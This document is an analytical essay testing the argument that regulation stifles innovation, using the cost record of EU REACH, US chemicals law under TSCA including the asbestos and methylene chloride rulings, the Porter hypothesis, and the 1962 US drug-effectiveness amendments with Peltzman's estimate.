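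Costs also look smaller as a share of turnover than as a share of profit. The 2% of turnover equalled 12% of value added and 30% of gross operating surplus, a rough measure of profit. Chemicals legislation alone therefore cost the equivalent of about 9% of that surplus.

Estimates differ even for registration. ChemSec had earlier cited a 2012 evaluation for the Commission that put registration costs at about 1% of firms' annual turnover, some 20 times ChemSec's later figure. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a company's registration spending is a larger share of its turnover in the years around a deadline than when averaged over 11 years.

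Mercer's second forecast is the fairest test of the industry studies because it assessed the final proposal. It predicted losses of €28 billion for France alone, more than five times the Commission's highest estimate for the whole EU. The Commission's revisions to the proposal had reduced its own estimate of direct costs by over four-fifths, yet Mercer's new figure was only slightly below Mercer's earlier range. These revisions therefore explain little of the gap between Mercer's forecast and the Commission's.

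Nobody has fully measured the wider losses that Mercer and Arthur D. Little predicted. The European Commission's 2015 study did not calculate the total cost of REACH and recommended a separate study to do so. The available evidence suggests that companies adapted. About 30% of respondents to the 2015 study's online survey had experienced substances being withdrawn, and the most common response was to switch suppliers or change the recipe. The 2012 evaluation found no sizeable effect on consumer prices.

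The first premise therefore does not hold for the predictions of mass job losses. It is harder to judge for Cefic's total, because the costs beyond registration remain uncertain.

### Why cost forecasts run high

ChemSec lists several other industry forecasts that proved too high. The British pesticide industry expected an EU law to ban or restrict 15% of pesticides and reduce cereal yields by 20–30%, but the number of approved pesticides rose from 250 in 2010 to 400 in 2014. Carmakers predicted that catalytic converters would add £400–600 to the cost of a car, but manufacturers later sold the converters to retailers for £30–50. The converter comparison is loose because the later price excludes other costs, for which the report has no figures. ChemSec also chose its examples to support a campaign, so they cannot show how often industry exaggerates.

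Wider research finds a smaller and less consistent bias. In 1999 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts and outcomes for 28 regulations. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three. *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006) reviewed this and other work for the Commission and added six European case studies. In many cases the forecast was about twice the actual cost. It was 6 to 10 times too high for British power stations, but only 10–20% too high for Belgian ceramics makers. In the Netherlands, which had collected good cost statistics since 1979, the forecast for an environmental plan with about 400 measures was just 13% too high overall, although climate measures cost more than expected.

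Harrington and his co-authors also examined forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution. For environmental and workplace rules, these forecasts were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. Total cost is unit cost multiplied by quantity, so if a forecast had the right unit cost but too high a total, companies must have removed less pollution than forecast, or fewer of them must have complied. Some of the apparent savings may therefore have come from weaker protection than expected.

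Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that companies knowingly supply biased figures. They attribute the largest errors to cheap new technology that companies adopted only after the rule was in place. Estimates based on prototypes also leave out the savings from mass production. When companies are unsure how technology will develop, they tend to choose a high figure. Some forecasts are based on an early draft of a rule and still circulate after lawmakers have softened it.

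US limits on the pollution that causes acid rain show both effects. Forecasts of the annual cost of the early proposals ranged from $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion. Forecasts for the version that Congress enacted, which let companies trade emission permits, were lower, at $2.3–6.0 billion. Later estimates based on actual spending were $1.0–1.4 billion. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, about a third of the fall came from changes to the proposal and the rest from compliance costing less than forecast.

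Regulators overestimate costs too. The US Environmental Protection Agency's cost forecasts for fuel and car emission standards were substantially too high. Industry's forecasts for fuel were the furthest off, at roughly two to six times the actual price increase. In Europe, Arthur D. Little first estimated that cleaner motor fuel would cost €75–80 billion, then concluded from Swedish and Finnish experience that such costs had been overestimated by up to 55%.

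This research justifies reducing an industry forecast, often by about half, but not ignoring it. REACH is an exception, because the regulator's forecast of registration costs was too low.

### Data, restrictions and health

REACH has given regulators data on more than 21,000 substances, many of which companies had sold for decades without supplying any. The data vary in quality, and the planned revision of the law was partly meant to improve them. They also cover only standard hazards. Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol concluded that a similar law in the late 1960s would probably not have prevented the damage from PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, or from the gases that deplete the ozone layer. The criteria of the time did not cover the effects that made these substances harmful. Registration now includes checks on whether a substance persists and accumulates, which should reveal such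 problems before the quantities become large.

The Candidate List has influenced companies before any ban. In a 2012 survey cited by ChemSec, 44% of companies said they had withdrawn products because of a listing, 43% had started to reformulate products and 25% had started to develop new substances as replacements. By 2015 the authorisation list contained 31 substances, and no company had applied to continue using about half of them.

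Restrictions, for which regulators bear the burden of proof, take longer. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages. The largest pending restriction concerns PFAS, very persistent substances often called "forever chemicals". According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), it covers about 10,000 compounds because regulating them one by one would be impractical.

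Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the Agency's committee for socio-economic analysis adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The committee supports a restriction, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) forecasts the legislation for early 2027. The day before the opinion, EU auditors warned that slow regulation and patchy enforcement were leaving people exposed to PFAS, according to Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026).

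The estimates of health benefits are also forecasts. In 2003 the Commission gave a figure of about €50 billion over 30 years, but only as an illustration, because it lacked the data for a full calculation. In 2005 researchers at Sheffield University, working for a trade union institute, estimated that REACH would reduce the cost of three work-related lung and skin diseases from about €170 billion to €78 billion over 30 years. The Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau (2006) describes another Commission study that predicted environmental benefits of up to €50 billion over 25 years. That study assumed that REACH would reduce the costs of chemical pollution by 10%.

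These benefits far exceed €3 billion, so REACH could be worthwhile even if most of them never appeared. If the cost were nearer 0.6% of turnover, the Commission's €50 billion alone would not show whether the law was worthwhile. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission said the effects are hard to measure because diseases can appear long after exposure and there is no clear picture of what would have happened without the law. *Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021) concentrated on gaps in the evidence on benefits because several studies had already examined the costs. Supporters' forecasts have therefore been tested less than industry's.

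### Effects on research and small firms

The Commission designed parts of REACH to help innovation. It raised the threshold for testing new chemicals from 10 kilograms a year to one tonne, and extended the maximum research exemption from two years to ten. It also estimated that the direct costs of the law would equal about 3% of the industry's research spending. Research would suffer if companies paid for the tests from a fixed research budget, but not necessarily if they hired extra staff or outside laboratories to do them.

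REACH both encouraged and hindered innovation, according to the European Commission's 2015 study. In a telephone survey of 1,076 companies, about 26% reported more research activity. In a separate online survey, only 10% said their research budgets had grown. Nearly half of the companies sampled had moved research resources to compliance, and about a third said new products took longer to reach the market. Two-thirds saw no effect on their international competitiveness.

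Many companies said that they did the additional research only to comply with the law and that it had not produced better products. Their customers might disagree in some cases, since removing a carcinogen from a product that still works as well is an improvement. The surveys record the opinions of regulated companies and do not compare these companies with similar ones outside REACH. They give some support to the third premise, that costs reduce the number of useful new products, but they can't show how many products Europe lost.

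The evidence that REACH burdens small firms is stronger. Much of the cost of registration is the same however little a company sells. In the average scenario of Fraunhofer ISI and Ökopol, registration cost between €1.31 and €13.10 per kilogram of one year's output in the 1–10 tonne band, but less than €0.25 above 1,000 tonnes. The European Commission's 2015 study found that small and medium-sized firms felt the costs more acutely and saw few benefits. One complaint was the price of "letters of access", which allow a company to use test data that others have paid for. Large firms also accounted for more than 80% of the use of the research exemption. According to the study, rising costs could drive small firms out or stop new ones from entering, which could hurt innovation in the long term.

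### The revision abandoned in 2026

In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH to improve registration data, simplify authorisation and restriction, and strengthen controls on imports. It postponed the proposal several times. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025 and that Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a revision. She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The article also mentions growing pressure from national governments, notably Germany's.

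The Commission will instead amend the technical annexes of REACH through a procedure that does not involve the Parliament. It could still ask for more data on substances made in small quantities, but it no longer appears to be considering a requirement to register polymers. The temporary exemption for polymers that it introduced in 2003 will therefore probably last for years more.

The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, describes an industry under pressure from high energy costs and foreign competitors, some of which ignore EU rules. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors made 2,603 checks in 29 European countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. European manufacturers therefore pay for tests that some of their competitors avoid. Better enforcement could reduce this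 disadvantage without weakening the law.

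## How United States chemicals law favoured old products over new ones

The second premise of the argument from innovation is that weaker rules leave new products freer. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, is a useful test of this premise because it was lenient overall but stricter with new chemicals than with old ones. Congress passed it in 1976 and tightened it in 2016.

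### The 1976 Act

Congress debated the law for five years. *From Microbes to Men* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, attributes the law's cumbersome form to the "close balance of opposing forces". The main dispute was over premarket review. Chemical companies argued that compulsory testing would be costly and would keep useful products off the market. The final law required companies to notify the EPA of a new chemical but not to get its approval.

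Congress also wrote the industry's argument into the Act. *Public Law 94-469* (1976), as the Act is formally known, directs the EPA not to impede innovation unduly or create "unnecessary economic barriers" to it, while guarding against unreasonable risks. This was an innovation principle of sorts, 37 years before European industry proposed one. It was stronger than the European Commission's version because the Act separately required the EPA to consider the effect on innovation before restricting a chemical.

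Chemicals already on the market, usually put at about 62,000, could stay there without any safety testing. Under the Act, makers were responsible for producing safety data, but the EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. This was hard to show without tests. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

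A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting production. It had to submit any safety data it already had, but did not have to run new tests. If the EPA took no action in that time, production could begin. This burden was modest, but old chemicals faced no comparable one.

### How grandfathering can protect a more harmful product

Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent that has been on sale since before 1976, and another company invents a safer one.

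1. The inventor notifies the EPA and waits for the review.
2. The EPA knows little about the new solvent, so it may ask for tests or limit how customers use it.
3. Customers who switch must obey those limits and keep records to prove it.
4. The EPA can't impose the same limits on the old solvent until it has proved an unreasonable risk.
5. The factory keeps the old solvent, and the inventor has less reason to develop another.

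The EPA may have good reasons to be cautious in the second step. But the workers' health depends on which solvent the factory uses, and the law makes the more harmful one cheaper and easier to buy.

In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, Engler (2026) told US senators that the EPA had restricted a biodegradable laundry ingredient because it might harm aquatic life, although it was less toxic to aquatic life than similar ingredients. He calculated that reaching the EPA's level of concern at the known processing site would have taken seven times the ingredient's annual production. He said customers often avoid restricted chemicals because a missing record can bring fines of nearly $50,000 a day, even if nobody is harmed. Engler reviewed chemicals at the EPA for 17 years, but he was testifying for a coalition formed by his employer, a law firm with chemical companies as clients,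 and the senators heard only his side of the case.

Favouring an old product over a new one does harm only if the new one is safer. Some replacements are not, and Engler excluded certain newer PFAS from his complaint because they may still pose an unreasonable risk.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos was one of the old products that the Act left on the market. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it causes cancer, and the EPA made it the test case for restricting an existing chemical. The agency announced its plan in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 148 lives, after discounting future lives in the same way as future costs:

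$450–800 million ÷ 148 = $3.0–5.4 million per life saved

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic and that the EPA could use TSCA against it. But the Act required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the EPA had compared its ban only with doing nothing further. The judges said the agency should have worked out the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest.

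They also objected to the EPA's calculations. The agency had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and cited lives saved after that as an unquantified benefit. By its own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at a cost of $43–76 million each. The agency had also declined to weigh the harm from likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens.

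The ruling placed a heavy burden of proof on the EPA. To regulate a product in any way, the agency needed "substantial evidence" that it posed an unreasonable risk. For a ban, it also had to show that no milder measure would work. The Fifth Circuit sent the rule back for reconsideration, so the EPA could have returned with better evidence or a milder rule. Instead it dropped the effort, and for the next 25 years it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under the same section. A small part of the 1989 rule survived because the court allowed the EPA to ban products that companies no longer made. The agency asked the Fifth Circuit (1992) to clarify what this meant for the first stage of the ban.

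Many officials and environmental groups concluded that weighing costs against benefits had made it impossible to ban even asbestos. Rothschild (2023) uses internal EPA documents to dispute this in *Unreasonable Risk*. The White House budget office caused much of the ten-year delay by holding up the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry. EPA officials then ignored risks to the general population, left out known diseases and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. They also refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. Rothschild argues that the standard values of a life at the time would have justified the rule as a whole. This is plausible at $3.0–5.4 million per life, but the ban on pipe would still have looked very expensive unless the EPA had counted many more lives.

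The failure of the asbestos ban kept a dangerous product on sale. Rothschild cites estimates that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of these deaths result from exposure decades ago, so the ban would have prevented only some of them.

### The bargain of 2016

Congress had never amended the basic structure of the Act by 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2009). Environmental groups wanted a stronger law but could not win Republican support. State laws changed this. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, including bans on flame retardants and on phthalates, which soften plastics. Companies could not easily make a different version of a product for each state, so they often reformulated products to meet the strictest standard. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade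 association, then pressed for uniform federal rules to replace what its president called "ill-conceived" state laws.

The result was the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. The House of Representatives passed it by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by voice vote.

The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines. It may not consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, only when choosing how to control that risk. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and the trial-like hearings that had slowed the asbestos rule, and made it easier for the EPA to order testing of chemicals. The EPA must also decide on every new chemical before production starts, so a company can no longer proceed simply because the agency has not responded.

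The industry obtained preemption, meaning that the federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. If the EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict it for the uses the agency examined. States also generally may not adopt new restrictions while the EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical. This goes well beyond floor preemption, which would allow stricter state laws. But restrictions that states adopted before 22 April 2016 remained in force.

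Rothschild thinks the Democrats were wrong to give up state powers in exchange for removing the cost test from risk findings, because that test had not been the real obstacle. Regulators must still decide which exposures to count and whether protective equipment works, and an administration friendly to industry can use those choices to find that a chemical is safe. That finding also takes away states' power to restrict the chemical.

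So far, preemption has given the industry less than it wanted. It applies to one chemical at a time and depends on the EPA acting first, so most chemicals remain open to state regulation. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), by Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies, still describes an "expanding universe" of state chemical rules.

### Old chemicals since the reform

By January 2021 the EPA had evaluated the first ten chemicals under the new law, and by the end of 2024 it had issued final rules on five of them. This is slow for a market with tens of thousands of chemicals, but the agency had issued none in the 25 years after the asbestos ruling. It began evaluating another 20 chemicals in December 2019. The law allows at most three and a half years for each evaluation, but the EPA had completed only a few of these by January 2025.

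The first of the five rules, issued in March 2024, bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. It covers certain gaskets and vehicle brakes, and the diaphragms used to make chlorine. The phase-out periods range from several months to several years. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that the EPA considered reopening the rule in 2025 but abandoned the idea that July.

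The American Chemistry Council and three state associations challenged the asbestos ban as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed all the challenges on 19 November in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). None of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members, so the judges did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. The ban stands, but it does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

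Two months earlier, on 15 September 2026, the same court had struck down an entire rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers. In that rule, the EPA had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million instead of the 25 that workplace law permits.

According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the judges held that the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use of the chemical instead of for the chemical as a whole. They also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) predicts that the ruling will affect many other TSCA rules because the judges were so critical of the EPA's methods.

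The court rejected the rule over the evidence about exposure, without finding methylene chloride safe. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA's own evaluation in 2020, during President Trump's first term, had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses. The decision supports Rothschild's view of the 2016 bargain, because the reform had left the EPA to prove exposure. The agency lost the rule after assuming in 2024 that workers used no protective equipment, whereas in 1989 it had lowered its estimate of the benefits by assuming that the equipment worked.

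### New chemicals since the reform

The legal deadline for reviewing a new chemical is still 90 days, although the EPA can extend it to 180. The American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) counts more than 444 chemicals waiting for a decision. About 92% had passed the 90-day deadline, and more than 300 had waited over a year. These are the industry's figures, but the senior Democrat on the House environment subcommittee has also called the backlog the programme's central problem.

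Engler's testimony gives the number of notices that companies submitted and the number of new chemicals that they then began to make or import.

| Year | Notices of new chemicals | Production or import started |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Usually at least 600 | 364 |
| 2017 | 437 | 301 |
| 2021 | Not given | 130 |
| 2025 | 156 | 42 |

Notices have fallen by about three-quarters and market entries by 88%. Engler blames the EPA's reading of the law, under which the agency restricts almost any chemical that poses more than a low hazard because somebody might one day use it unsafely. He says companies have stopped paying for tests because good results neither speed up the review nor prevent restrictions. If he is right, a reform meant to produce more safety data has discouraged companies from collecting it.

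The table is the best evidence that the stricter law reduced innovation, but it has no comparison group. The fee for a standard notice rose from $2,500 before the reform to $37,000 in 2024, which would discourage some submissions regardless of how the EPA judged them. The backlog also lowers the number of market entries. The figures do not distinguish a safer detergent from a chemical that the law was right to deter. But the potential loss is large. *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?*, an article from Indiana University, cites a survey in which new products consistently brought US chemical makers 10–20% of their revenue.

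The second premise is partly right. New chemicals reached the market more easily under the weak law of 1976 than they have since 2016. But even the weak law favoured old chemicals over new ones, and this relative treatment determines whether a safer product can replace a more harmful one. The 2016 reform has probably widened the gap, because reviews of new chemicals became much stricter while most old chemicals still await evaluation. Engler says some companies now launch products elsewhere, including in the EU, where REACH treats old and new chemicals alike.

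### The proposals of 2026

In January 2026 Republican leaders of a House committee published a draft law covering testing, new chemicals, existing chemicals and overlaps with other federal laws. In February the Senate's environment committee released a narrower draft, which would change the standard for judging new chemicals and create faster routes to approval. A separate Senate bill, the Sound Science Act, would bar the EPA from assuming that companies break other federal laws, such as those on workplace safety. The methylene chloride ruling has since given industry part of what that bill would provide.

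The industry argues that slow reviews drive innovation abroad. Companies have abandoned products because their markets disappeared during the wait, and Engler mentions a company that went into liquidation before the EPA finished its review. He asked Congress to exclude everyday hazards that companies already manage and dangers that are only hypothetical.

Other witnesses told Congress that the delays come mainly from incomplete data. Engler disputes this, but he lists poorly prepared submissions among the causes. He also says that a lack of resources is not the problem, since the EPA made about as many decisions after a 2023 budget increase as before, yet he asks Congress for more money. Some groups think that the EPA approves too many new chemicals. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two of these groups filed in August over chemicals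 for making semiconductors.

A better objection to relaxing the reviews is that a new chemical becomes an existing one as soon as it is on the market. The EPA must then prove an unreasonable risk to restrict it, and the methylene chloride case shows how hard that is, so the first review may be the only practical opportunity to prevent harm. Faster reviews would help safer products compete. Faster action against harmful old products would also help, without accepting more risk from new chemicals, but the Senate draft does not significantly change how existing chemicals are evaluated.

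Both drafts would also renew the EPA's power to charge fees, which pay for about a quarter of the programme. Industry groups had hoped that the expiry of this power, due on 30 September 2026, would force Congress to amend the law. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress instead extended the fees until 11 December through a temporary spending law, signed on 2 September, and postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. The Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could renew the fees again, but not make more substantial changes.

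### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict rules can also encourage innovation. Four years later, he and Claas van der Linde added that the savings from such innovation could partly or even fully offset the cost of complying. Managers have limited time and information, so they may overlook ways to save materials and energy until a rule makes them look. Porter meant rules that set a demanding goal, let companies choose how to meet it and give them time to adapt.

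The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies should not need a law to make profitable improvements, and that Porter relied on selected success stories. Later researchers usually distinguish a weak version of Porter's hypothesis, that regulation prompts some innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of the rule.

There is good evidence for the weak version. In 2016 Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies in the EU's emissions trading system with similar companies outside it. They found that the system increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by up to 10% without reducing their other patenting. Older American evidence is less clear. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not obtain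 more patents.

The strong version has much less support. In 2011, Paul Lanoie and colleagues published an analysis of a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven industrialised countries. They found that stricter policy led to more environmental research, which improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the policy's cost. A rule can therefore prompt useful inventions and still cost companies money overall, in which case it has to be justified mainly by the harm it prevents.

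None of these studies deals specifically with chemicals law. TSCA is also very different from the rules Porter recommended, because it put most of the pressure on companies that had already developed something new. State bans on old chemicals are closer to what he recommended. Rothschild cites Maine, which restricted BPA, an ingredient of some plastics, in children's products. The toymaker Hasbro then removed BPA from its whole range. This did not necessarily involve an invention, but it created a market for alternatives.

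The EPA made a similar argument for its 1989 asbestos ban, saying that companies would soon invent substitutes where none existed. The Fifth Circuit agreed that a ban "can lead to great innovation" but required a stronger case for banning a product that nobody could yet replace. The EPA had offered temporary waivers in case no substitute appeared, but companies would have had to prove that they deserved one, and the agency intended to grant very few. The judges were right that a regulator can't count on a future invention. But where asbestos brakes or gaskets already have substitutes, companies only need time to switch, which a ban can give them through a phase-out period.

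## Proof of effectiveness for drugs and the number of new medicines

The third premise of the argument from innovation is that the cost of a rule will reduce the number of useful new products. Its strongest support comes from the United States, where in 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new medicine works, in addition to proof that it is safe. The number of new medicines then fell by more than half. Economists have argued for over 50 years about how much of that fall the law caused and what patients lost as a result.

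### From drug prices to thalidomide

After 107 people died from a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, was mainly interested in prices. In December 1959 his antitrust subcommittee opened hearings on the drug industry that lasted almost three years. Wilkening (2021) describes evidence that different manufacturers had charged the same $5.10 for sixteen antibiotic tablets for almost a decade. About 1,300 drug makers had FDA approval, but 22 dominated the industry. In *Allied Against Reform*, Tobbell lists what the reformers wanted, including shorter patents on prescription drugs and a rule requiring doctors to prescribe by generic name,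 so that patients could get cheaper copies.

Kefauver's bill had little chance of passing by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of the women had babies with missing or severely shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it in the United States because the company's evidence of safety was more anecdotal than clinical. Both houses of Congress passed a revised bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962.

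The revised bill did little about prices. According to the National Library of Medicine, Congress deleted most of Kefauver's pricing amendments and would probably have passed no law without thalidomide. The proposals to shorten patents and require generic prescribing failed, but companies did have to start using generic names in their advertisements.

### What drug makers and doctors predicted

The Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962* collects statements by the bill's opponents. One opponent argued that overcautious regulation that blocked penicillin 20 years earlier would have saved some lives but lost "a multitude". Another warned that regulations should not "hamstring the medical advances produced by the industry". The American Medical Association also objected, and its chairman, Hugh Hussey, told Congress that only the doctor treating a patient could judge whether a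 drug worked for that patient.

Within a year of the law, companies were saying that it harmed drug research. In July 1963 the medical director of Eli Lilly said that the number of researchers registered to test its drugs had halved in two years because of the paperwork. An executive at Lederle Laboratories said the firm had closed "a lot of projects" and that companies would have "less inclination to take the long gamble". A committee of American medical colleges received 650 replies to a questionnaire and concluded that university doctors would probably do less and less research on new drugs.

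Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lilly's two years began more than a year before Kennedy signed the law. The companies also worked hard to win doctors over. Tobbell quotes a physician at Wyeth Laboratories who told an industry audience in 1964 that friendly researchers were the industry's "best offense", because they could make its case to the FDA and to other doctors. But many doctors had their own reason to dislike the law, since they feared the government would decide what they could prescribe.

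The companies' spending on research continued to rise, even after inflation, but the number of new drugs they got for the money fell.

### What the amendments required

The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes the main changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug had the effect they claimed, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing. The FDA had 180 days to decide on an application, and its silence no longer counted as approval. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, obtain the patients' informed consent and report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.

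Congress also applied the new standard to old drugs, requiring the FDA to evaluate the effectiveness of every drug it had approved only for safety between 1938 and 1962. When Congress regulated chemicals 14 years later, it instead let existing products stay on the market untested.

In an article excerpted on Econlib, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call Kefauver's law a second thalidomide disaster. They point out that thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law. They conclude that Kefauver's bill had almost nothing to do with the thalidomide tragedy.

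This is true of the effectiveness requirement but not of the whole law. The company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed children in the United States. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that companies at the time could distribute an experimental drug freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled it as experimental. The 1962 controls on human testing closed that gap.

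### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active substance nobody has sold before, and estimated the law's effect in three steps:

1. He measured how the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 had followed demand, using figures such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors.
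2. He used this relationship to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law.
3. He attributed the whole difference between the prediction and the actual number to the law.

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, gives the result as a reduction from 41 new drugs a year to 16:

(41 − 16) ÷ 41 = 61%

Peltzman then compared what consumers gained by wasting less money on ineffective drugs with what they lost because useful drugs never reached the market. He concluded that the law's net effect on consumers was as bad as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

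This conclusion depends on how many of the missing drugs were any good. Peltzman reasoned that if the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, fewer new drugs would have disappointed doctors, so new drugs should have held their sales better than before, but he found that they did not. He also looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that under 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. He concluded that consumers' losses from ineffective or hastily marketed drugs had been "trivial compared to their gains from innovation".

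The study had a lasting influence in Washington. The president's annual economic report cited it in 1975 and again in the 1980s as evidence that drug regulation was too strict.

### How much of the fall the law caused

Peltzman's method predicts the number of new drugs from demand alone, so it wrongly attributes to the law anything else that made drugs harder to discover or develop after 1962. In 1978 the Duke University economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas examined several such causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

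Easy discoveries may have been running out. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, argued that the previous generation had produced antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and many other kinds of drug, and that opportunities for new or useful related drugs shrank as the gaps in medical knowledge closed. He noted that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany. Others who shared this view added that the remaining major diseases were the ones scientists understood least. In the United States, the number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, before the law was passed.

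The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that thalidomide itself had made doctors less willing to prescribe new drugs and companies less willing to risk their reputations on them. He thought the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Safety testing had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted some of the new tests even without being required to, to avoid lawsuits.

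In 1972, Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of exhausted research opportunities. He used the number of new drugs in earlier years to measure how many opportunities companies had already used up, and found that both had an effect. His equation implies that regulation alone multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the measure of exhausted opportunities lost its statistical significance, so it was too unstable to separate the two effects.

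They turned to Britain for a better comparison. British companies also did a lot of research and had access to the same science, and thalidomide had affected their country more directly. Britain introduced pre-sale safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per $1 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

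| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, they account for the remaining factor of two. More detailed calculations, which also allowed for longer development times and slower FDA reviews, gave factors of 1.8 to 2.3. The economists concluded that the amendments had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug.

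This can be turned into a rough number of lost drugs. Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States in 1957–61 but only 76 in 1967–71, which is 157 fewer. If the law multiplied the cost of each drug by 1.8 to 2.3, the same research budget would otherwise have produced:

76 × 1.8 = 137 drugs

76 × 2.3 = 175 drugs

The law would then explain 61 to 99 of the 157 missing drugs, or about 40–60% of the fall, whereas Peltzman attributed the whole fall to it. The loss would be larger if companies would also have spent more on research without the law. That is plausible, because one study estimated that the pre-tax return on drug research was 22.8% in the early 1960s and 6.6% for drugs introduced from 1966 to 1972.

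The comparison with Britain biases the estimate of the American law's effect in both directions. Britain tightened its own rules in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet American standards, so regulation may also have caused some of the British fall, which would make the estimate too low. The calculations also count all of 1962 as a year under the new law, although the law did not exist until October, and this makes the estimate too high.

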